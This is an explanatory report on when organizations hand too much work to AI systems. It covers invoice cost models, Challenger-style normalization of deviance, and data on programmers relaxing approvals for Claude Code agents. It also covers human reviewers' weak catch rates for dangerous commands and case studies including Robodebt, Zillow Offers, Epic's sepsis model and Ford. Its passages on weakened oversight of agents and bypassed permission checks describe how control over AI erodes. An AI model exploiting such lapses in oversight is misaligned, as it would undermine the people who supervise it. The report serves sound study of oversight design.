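| Higher payment limit | 3% | $1,000 | 20% | $25.75 | $32 |
| Photographed invoices | 5% | $1,000 | 20% | $41.75 | $32 |

The AI remains cheaper than the clerks until the photographs arrive, a change no manager approved. By then the expected loss from uncaught errors has risen from $1.20 to $40 per invoice, although the AI has not changed. The increase is so large because checks are weaker, each uncaught error loses more money and errors are more frequent, and these effects multiply.

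The AI's work may even appear to be improving in the company's records. In the first 1,000 invoices, the AI makes about 30 errors and the clerks catch 24. Once the clerks check only a quarter of the invoices, they catch about six errors for every 1,000 processed. A manager who counts recorded errors sees a 75% fall, although wrong payments have risen from six to 24 per 1,000 invoices.

Programming tools have grown in a similar way, according to *The LLM Peter Principle*, a post on the blog Perhaps worth considering. In mid-2024 the code editor Cursor had a mode in which the user chose some files and the AI edited them. It worked well, so Cursor added a mode in which the AI found the files and ran commands itself. Newer tools let an AI direct groups of other AIs. The post compares each step to a promotion under the Peter Principle, but adds that the AI eventually became very good at the second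 job after doing it badly at first. A software firm that had never gone beyond the first mode would have ended up delegating too little.

### Why risks come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this kind of drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. In 1981 engineers found that gas had eroded a ring on the shuttle program's second flight. The flight had ended safely, so they decided that some erosion was acceptable. More flights came back with damage, and the engineers took each safe return as a reason to accept damage on the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that a group comes to see departures from its own standard as normal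 because nothing bad has followed.

NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, but Vaughan thought that managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. If she was right, better incentives alone might not have prevented the disaster, because the people involved no longer saw the danger.

Their experience was also a poor guide to the final launch. The air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and rubber stiffens in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found ring damage on three of the 20 flights with ring temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The overall record of 17 undamaged flights out of 24 did not show that difference, just as an average for all invoices does not show the AI's trouble with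 photographs.

One disaster can't show how often such drift ends badly, because organizations that were right to relax a rule are rarely written about. Experiments give better evidence of how people react to luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, in which only luck prevents harm. Participants rated the manager of a space mission about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when it had succeeded without a near miss, and lower when it had failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three cases.

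Other participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive in weather that could wreck it. Those who knew of earlier drives through such weather without damage were more willing to take the risk. They had the same figures for the chance of damage as everyone else, but the danger felt smaller to them.

Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found this effect in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* when a near miss reminded people how close they had come to harm. A report that a clerk stopped a payment to a fraudster may therefore encourage more caution than a report that the same month passed without losses.

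Some loosening after good results is reasonable, because a long run of correct payments gives a company some evidence about an AI's error rate. The company goes wrong when it counts unchecked payments as correct, or treats an error that a clerk happened to catch as proof that the AI is safe. The security researcher Johann Rehberger similarly argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that companies trust unreliable AI systems with more and more because no attack on them has yet succeeded.

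### How people supervise AI agents

The best data on loosening limits come from programmers who use AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages through tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times.

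The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was gradual, with no jump when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only reason.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The improved results suggest that people were not just getting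 careless.

Experienced users may, however, interrupt more often without paying closer attention. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while another 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they inform or correct the agent in about three turns out of a hundred. The Decoder, a technology news site, also stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newcomers. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who complete 750 sessions in a few months are also unusually keen, and may have been more trusting from the start.

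The effect of dropping approvals also depends on how carefully people were reviewing requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

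Anthropic published this study to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. But even if programmers at work were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some users must reject plans because they wanted something else, but users probably give more thought to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

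Giving up step-by-step approval can therefore be sensible if something better replaces it. Programmers can often test the result and undo a mistake, and Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. But in many cases nothing replaced the approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. About half of the agent's command-line users had given it standing permission for some commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Outside programming, watching and stepping in may work less well, because a clerk watching an AI approve invoices sees nothing unusual when it approves a wrong one.

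People don't relax every limit equally. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. The students readily let it find files and plan a schedule. They were much warier of letting it email a professor, and rated their wish for it to ask first at 4.65 out of 5. They were less cautious about having it check a final assignment before submission, although the stakes were higher. Pochampally and colleagues think people worry most about actions that others will see and that can't be undone. If so, staff may guard an AI's emails more carefully than its bookkeeping, where mistakes can do more damage but stay out of sight. Each student took part only once, so the experiment can't show whether this caution would have lasted.

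People are still heavily involved at Google, a leading AI developer. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating parts of its AI research, but that humans remained involved and there was no significant overall acceleration. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), reports that as of September, AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of proposals to add code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made corrections or rewrote important parts.

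These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, since a programmer can let an agent run without approving individual actions and still redirect it several times before the result is good enough. Neither company's figures measure how many errors people caught. The 88% describes a single point in time, so it can't show whether people are becoming less involved.

### Why a human reviewer may not restore safety

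An organization worried about an AI's mistakes will often have a person check its work. Let v be the cost of reviewing one case and q the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The AI's full cost per case is then

c_A + v + e_A(1 − q)L

In the invoice example, the system errs on 5% of invoices, a review costs $3, and each error costs $1,000. The clerks' full cost is $32.

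| Errors the reviewer catches | AI, full cost per invoice |
|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 |
| 70% | $19.00 |
| 44% | $32.00 |
| 13.6% | $47.20 |
| 5% | $51.50 |
| No review | $51.00 |

With a careful reviewer, the AI is far cheaper than the clerks. If the catch rate drops below 44%, the handover becomes over-delegation, even though a person still signs off on every payment. Below 6%, the review costs more than it saves. The 13.6% and 5% catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, and nobody knows whether invoice reviewers would do as badly. A company could find out by planting known errors among the invoices.

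At a loss of $200 per error, the AI costs $11 without review, compared with $16 for the clerks. Adding a $3 review is then worthwhile only if it catches more than 30% of errors. Removing a check can be the right decision when mistakes cost little, because the check can use up much of what the AI saves.

As an AI improves, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors, even if fewer errors get through overall. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is harder to resist when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Still, misses fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%.

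Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that better AI might increase the total number of mistakes. In his model, a reviewer can either make the effort to get a case right or accept the AI's answer. Suppose the reviewer makes the effort only when the AI's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI improves from 85% to 92% accuracy, the reviewer stops checking its answers and starts accepting them, so the accuracy of the final decisions falls from 100% to 92%. Dell'Acqua exaggerates the danger by assuming that a reviewer who makes the effort is always right.

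Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international survey had measured. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75%. They knew these figures and practiced with the AI first. Recruiters with the better AI followed it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those with the weaker one.

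Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI took about as long, and those with the weaker AI took about ten seconds more. So the weaker AI made recruiters work harder than usual, and there is little sign that the better one led them to put in less effort.

The effect on accuracy is doubtful. Recruiters decided correctly about 74% of the time with the better AI and 75% with the weaker one, which could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and even that was borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, suspects that the accuracy result would not hold up if the experiment were repeated. The instructions described the two AIs in different words and with different numbers, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

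Collins also notes that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had left it alone. For accuracy to drop to 74%, they must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. The formula for the reviewed AI leaves out this kind of harm. A reviewer who blocks correct payments also does harm, and trying harder may not help if the reviewer is worse at the task than the AI.

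A reviewer's sense of responsibility matters too. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes a Boston Consulting Group study of more than 1,200 personnel and finance professionals. They all reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. Some believed a person had written it, others an AI tool, and others a named AI "employee". Those who thought the AI employee had written it found fewer errors, felt less accountable for mistakes, and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the work.

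Rogelberg doesn't say how many fewer errors they found, so the effect may be small. Still, nearly a third of managers in the study said their organizations presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed AI agents on the organization chart. Many hoped this would make staff more willing to use AI, but the participants who reviewed the AI employee's work were no more willing and worried more about losing their jobs.

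A second reviewer helps only if both people keep checking carefully. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of the invoice system's errors, and each missed error costs $1,000, for a full cost of $19 per invoice. Two reviewers who work independently and just as carefully catch 91%, and the cost falls to $11.50. But if each relies on the other and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, fewer than one careful reviewer would, and the cost rises to $25.

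A person may also add little to a good automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six that it had missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If invoice reviewers improved the catch rate by the same amount, their work would save about 28 cents per invoice and cost $3.

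### When the work can't come back

A company can undo any of these steps as long as someone can still do the work. That ability can also disappear without a decision. Suppose the invoice department loses a fifth of its clerks each year and doesn't replace them because the AI handles most of the invoices. After three years, about half remain. Each year's saving looks sensible, and nobody ever proposes giving up the ability to take the work back.

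The clerks who stay may get worse at processing invoices without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined doctors' work at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, an invoice department would become less able both to check the AI's work and to take that work back, because the same clerks often do both.

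Keeping enough clerks in practice to take over at once costs money. In the earlier example, a company that would need six months to rebuild its team faced an expected loss of $150,000 from a 10% chance that the AI was much worse than it seemed. If an AI saves $5 per invoice and carries the same risk every year, perhaps because the vendor may change it, the expected loss is $1.25 on each of 120,000 invoices, so the company should be willing to spend up to a quarter of its savings on a reserve of clerks. If it could hire capable replacements within a month, the reserve would be worth only about 21 cents per invoice.

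Sometimes the vendor removes the option to go back. *The LLM Peter Principle* describes repeatedly returning to Cursor's older mode while the new agents were unreliable, but that mode "was soon disabled."

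## What documented failures show about the causes

An organization may give an AI system a task beyond its competence because of the system's success on earlier tasks, cost pressure, misplaced trust or a gradual loosening of limits. The events leading up to the decision would differ by cause, so a well-documented failure can help distinguish these causes.

When an organization expanded a system's role because of its past performance, the system had already succeeded at a similar task. When managers were under cost pressure, they either budgeted the savings before anyone tested the system or proceeded despite warnings. When managers trusted the system too much, they had probably misread a test result or accepted a vendor's figure. When the limits on a system's use shifted gradually, nobody can identify the decision that gave the system its authority.

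Nearly every automation project has a savings estimate, so an estimate suggests cost pressure only if it came before the evidence about the system or if bad evidence could not have stopped the project. Past success often leads people to trust a system too much, so past success and misplaced trust will often both explain the same case. The best way to distinguish misplaced trust from cost pressure is to find out what people knew, because a manager who knew that a system would fail did not hand over the work out of a mistaken belief about it.

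### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare. Because the scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning, it is evidence about how organizations delegate rather than about what AI can do.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the earnings people declared with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. They examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to reveal an overpayment, and asked employers for exact pay details if the person couldn't explain the mismatch. According to the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, whose overview is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the scheme instead made people go online and account for the mismatch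 themselves. If they did not, the system spread their income evenly over the period their employer had reported, recalculated their benefit for each fortnight, and claimed back the difference.

This gives the wrong answer for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. If the employer reported the wages as covering the whole year, the system spreads them into A$500 for every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bills the person A$2,600, though they owe nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty.

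Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, sought legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation," according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Macdonald (2023) adds in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that an assistant director at Human Services had reservations that year about putting the proposal forward without testing.

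In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the draft budget proposal stated that no new law was needed, and it did not mention averaging. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The May budget included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from the package, mostly from Robodebt.

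The pilots came after the budget had been settled, and only about 40% of people in them contacted the department. At that rate, some 520,000 of the 867,000 cases the department planned to review would be decided by averaging. Human Services nevertheless introduced the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. It had left its compliance team's phone number off the letters because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

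Public criticism led Human Services to pause the scheme in January 2017. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the 2015 proposal was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated, including Morrison.

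Tribunals ruled against averaging many times while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that and had to repay it. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

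Cost pressure explains Robodebt better than any other cause. The government budgeted the savings before the pilots, and a legal warning disappeared from the proposal within weeks. Misplaced trust does not explain the conduct of officials who had read the legal advice as well, but it may explain why other members of the cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging.

Past success also played a part. Record matching had been good at finding files worth examining, and the department began to treat its results as proof of debt. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, officials seem to have assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches hid debts on the same scale. But staff had already examined the most promising files from each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money.

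### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, has published automated estimates of house prices since 2006. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses to renovate and resell. In February 2021 it began using its published estimate as the opening cash offer for some houses.

Estimating what a house would sell for now is a different task from buying houses to resell, which requires predicting what each one will sell for after renovation. Zillow closed its home-buying business after finding it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

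Buying also turns harmless errors into losses. Suppose a company values ten houses, each worth $400,000, and overestimates five by $20,000 and underestimates the other five by the same amount. Its estimates are right on average. But if it offers what it estimates and owners know what their houses are worth, only the five with high offers will sell, and the company will overpay by $20,000 each time. Real owners are less certain, so the effect is weaker. Still, a company could publish good estimates for years without discovering this problem.

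Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It reduced the value of its houses by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Zillow planned to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021), so the loss was around 8% of a typical price. The company expected to lose at least another $240 million in the fourth quarter.

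Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." Zillow also told shareholders that its forecasts had missed in both directions. Earlier in the year, houses had sold for more than it predicted. Managers have less reason to investigate mistakes that make money, so those errors may have done little to reduce confidence in the forecasts.

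Zillow's accounts still contained reasons for caution. The division that bought and sold houses lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020 and another $118 million in the first half of 2021. Zillow kept expanding, and revenue from Zillow Offers in the third quarter of 2021 was more than six times the figure a year earlier, though this exaggerates the growth because Zillow had stopped buying houses for part of 2020. Early losses are normal for a new business, so they did not prove that the forecasts were bad.

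Zillow had succeeded at estimating prices, so the case fits promotion on past performance. Human projection may have made buying houses look like a small next step, since a person who values houses well could probably also buy them well. The company's filings don't show whether its managers reasoned that way, but they do show misplaced trust, because Barton admitted that the forecasts were much less reliable than the company had believed.

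Competition may have mattered too. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had raised its offers to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, and had limited its pricing staff's power to lower them. If that is right, part of the loss came from managers who wanted more houses than the forecasts justified. Zillow's public explanation also changed within weeks. When it paused new purchases in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations. That explanation and the later one can both be true, because the longer a house waits for renovation, the further ahead Zillow has to forecast its price.

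Opendoor kept buying houses and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the market turned. This suggests that the task was hard for any company and that Zillow's model may not have been unusually poor. A better model might have reduced Zillow's losses, but buying fewer houses until the first ones had sold would also have reduced them. At Zillow's third-quarter pace, a company that takes six months to resell a house would buy about 19,000 before it knew how the first purchases turned out.

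### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic, which sells medical records software to many American hospitals, developed a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, often with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

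The hospitals let the model choose which patients to interrupt staff about, but doctors and nurses decided what to do about each alert.

Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, reported a score of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

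At an alert level within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| Outcome at the Michigan hospital | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model flagged the patient | 6,971 |
| Model flagged a patient who developed sepsis | 843 |
| Model missed a patient who developed sepsis | 1,709 |
| Model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics | 183 |

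Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and about 38 to find one whose treatment was late. If each assessment took ten minutes, finding one late treatment would take more than six hours. The work could still be worthwhile if it saved lives, but the study did not measure whether it would.

Epic objected that the study used a hypothetical alert level, whereas hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. This is a reasonable objection to the figures in the table, but it does not explain the score of 0.63, which is the area under the curve and covers every possible alert level.

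A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. When Wong and colleagues included predictions made up to three hours after sepsis began, the model's score rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then staff have often noticed the illness and responded, and the model could use their responses, such as an order for antibiotics, as evidence. Epic's figure could therefore be accurate but a poor guide to how well the model would warn staff about sepsis they had missed.

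Later research supports this explanation. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, published *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

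The sepsis model is the clearest of the four cases of misplaced trust, because hospitals accepted a vendor's performance figure for a task that differed from theirs. There is less evidence for the other explanations. The model came with software that hospitals already used, so it was easy to switch on and perhaps to adopt without a formal decision, but nobody has published a study of how the hundreds of hospitals decided to use it.

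Abandoning the model everywhere could also have been a mistake. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients at a hospital system in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists could see the model's alerts, patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks. The pharmacists' involvement may account for some of the benefit. Still, a weak predictor can be worth having if staff respond to its alerts efficiently.

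In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 results are therefore not a fair measure of the current version.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the company had relied too heavily on automation to improve car quality. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce a good car. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said, "We had been relying more and more on automated quality systems," and that Ford had not got the results it wanted. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* quotes both men and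 reports that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. They trained younger staff, looked for faults in designs and reprogrammed the AI tools.

Many news sites told a more dramatic story. Bradley's *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (2026) reports that Ford fired many of its engineers in favor of AI and later rehired them. Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* makes the same claim in its headline. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, also makes this claim.

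Ford's statements don't support that version. Ford (2026) wrote that it had "hired roughly 300 veteran engineers" to review designs, and did not say that AI had replaced them. In a later statement, quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent." That statement doesn't mention former employees, although Galhotra had said that Ford "brought back technical specialists" and SupplyChainBrain reports that many of the hires had worked there before. Together, the statements support GoAuto's account that Ford brought back, hired or promoted about 350 people over three years.

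Some of those people may have left because managers expected automation to do their work. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Poon was vague about why experienced staff had left and that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. But the American car industry as a whole was cutting office jobs in those years, and Ford has not publicly connected these departures to AI.

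The cost of the mistake is also unclear. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of that came from faults that the automated systems missed. It is just as hard to tell whether the veterans caused the recovery. In 2026 Ford had the best score among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car owners by the research firm JD Power, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, down from 193 a year earlier. Over the same few years, Ford had replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing. Ford attributed its largest improvement, in the cars' entertainment and information systems, to better software. JD Power (2026) reported that quality also improved across the industry.

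Ford kept using AI. Rogelberg describes a system in 33 plants that uses smartphone cameras to check hose and electrical connections and alerts a worker when it finds a fault. The task is narrow and a person responds quickly. Ford would have lost a useful tool if it had concluded that AI was unsuitable for quality control.

Poon's admission is evidence of misplaced trust. Galhotra's phrase "more and more" suggests that Ford's reliance on automation grew gradually, perhaps through something like normalization of deviance, but he did not describe how it happened. Ford had strong reasons to cut costs, but no public record shows that it set a savings target or ignored a warning.

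### Comparing the cases

| Case | Earlier success on a nearby task | Savings or growth put ahead of evidence | Test misread or figure accepted | No identifiable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Partly: matching had helped staff choose files | Yes: savings budgeted before the pilots, legal warning left out | Perhaps by some ministers, but not by officials who had read the advice | No: a committee approved it on 25 March 2015 |
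| Zillow Offers | Yes: published price estimates | According to press reports, but not company filings | Yes: forecasts less reliable than assumed | No for the launch, unclear for the expansion |
| Epic sepsis model | Partly: good scores when staff had already begun to act | No public evidence | Yes: vendor's figure accepted | Unknown, and probably different at each hospital |
| Ford | Unknown | No public evidence | Partly: executives admitted a mistaken belief, but described no test | Possibly: reliance grew over time |

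Misplaced trust appears in some form in every row, partly because the explanation is so broad. Almost anyone whose project fails can say they expected it to go better, and that is easier for an executive to admit than having ignored a warning. The evidence of misplaced trust is strongest in the sepsis case, where researchers can compare the vendor's figure with an independent one.

Evidence of cost pressure is clearest in the case that was investigated most thoroughly. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, many of which officials would not have released voluntarily. Outsiders know about Ford only from a press call and a few prepared statements. A Ford manager may have received a memo warning about the automated systems, but no reporter has seen one. The table therefore can't show that governments give in to cost pressure more than companies do.

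Official inquiries can also miss things. The Ombudsman cleared Robodebt in 2017 after an official misled him, and a case study written that year would have called it a lawful program with some early problems. Later investigators know the outcome, which makes it easier for them than for people at the time to pick out the warnings from everything else that was said.

### Why failures alone can't establish a cause

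All four cases became public because something went wrong, which makes it hard to judge how much any cause contributed. Suppose 1,000 organizations hand work to an AI, 700 of them set a savings target before testing it, and 100 of the handovers fail. Even if savings targets had no effect on failure, about 70 of the 100 failures would involve one.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
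| Savings target set before testing | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| No such target | 30 | 270 | 10% |

Organizations failed just as often without an early savings target as with one. But an investigator who studied only the failures would find such a target in 70% of them and might well blame it. To learn whether early targets do harm, the investigator would also have to examine successful handovers, which few people write about in the same detail.

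The causes also combine. Zillow's good price estimates, its confidence in its forecasts and its wish to catch up with Opendoor may each have been necessary for a loss of that size. If so, there is no correct way to divide the $304 million among them. Acting on any one of them might have prevented most of the loss, so identifying the main cause is less important for a company choosing a remedy.

Well-known failures also don't show how common over-delegation is. Four cases, or six with Commonwealth Bank and Klarna, are consistent with a failure rate of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Nobody has counted the handovers that went well or the failures that stayed private, and companies have little reason to disclose mistakes such as overpaying suppliers for a year.

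Under-delegation is even less visible. When a hospital declines to use a model that would have caught some infections earlier, its patients don't know this, and no public inquiry follows. A collection of published failures will therefore make caution look safer than it is.

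## How a deployment gate works

A good deployment gate stops an AI that would do a task badly and lets through one that would do it well. The organization has to build the gate before seeing any results and before anyone spends the expected savings.

### The parts of a gate

For the invoice system, a complete gate might look like this:

| Part of the gate | What the invoice company does | Main cause it addresses |
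|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the target task | Names typed invoices from existing suppliers, and excludes photographs and new suppliers | Gradual loosening of limits |
| Evidence from that task | Tests the system on its own typed invoices, not on emails or benchmark questions | Promotion on past performance |
| Shadow running | Compares the system's decisions with the clerks' before it can release money | Miscalibrated trust |
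| Pass mark fixed in advance | Writes down how many errors it will accept in how many invoices | Cost pressure and miscalibrated trust |
| Independent decider | Gives the decision to someone who does not collect the savings | Cost pressure |
| Staged autonomy | Lets the system release small payments first | Miscalibrated trust |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Suspends the system if an audit finds too many errors | Gradual loosening of limits |
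| People able to take the work back | Keeps some clerks in practice | Cost pressure |
| New test after a change | Tests again when the vendor changes the model or the invoices change | Gradual loosening of limits |

The task definition has to be narrow enough for people to notice when the AI goes beyond it. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, considers "help with customer support" too broad and prefers something closer to using approved help articles to draft replies to billing questions. The result also has to be checkable. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose handing over a task only if its outcome can be verified, and otherwise dividing it into smaller tasks until each one can be. For example, a clerk can check whether an AI matched an invoice to the right order, while it is hard for anyone to check whether it manages supplier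 relations well.

In shadow running, the system and a clerk each decide whether to pay an invoice, and the company follows the clerk. When they disagree, someone has to work out which was right. A company that counted every disagreement as an error by the AI would reject good systems. If a clerk and an AI each err on 2% of invoices, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 3.9%. That is more than the 3.1% error rate the company can accept from the AI when an error costs $1,000. The clerk and the AI can also both be wrong about the same invoice, so an expert should check a random sample of the invoices on which they agreed.

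Running the AI on past cases is cheaper. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for a particular job, notes that this works when the AI finishes before anyone acts on its answer. It works less well when the AI's output changes what happens next. Old transcripts can't show how a customer would have replied to a chatbot, and last year's invoices can't show whether fraudsters will change their methods once they know software approves payments.

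The person who applies the pass mark should not be the one who benefits from the savings. Robodebt's pilots had little chance of stopping the scheme, because the government had already budgeted for the savings. But someone who can only be blamed for errors will reject too much. The company can reduce both dangers by judging that person on whether they applied the pass mark correctly, whatever happens afterward. Holmström's proposal is weaker on this point because, although risk and legal staff review the terms, it leaves the approval to a senior business owner, who may well be under pressure to save money.

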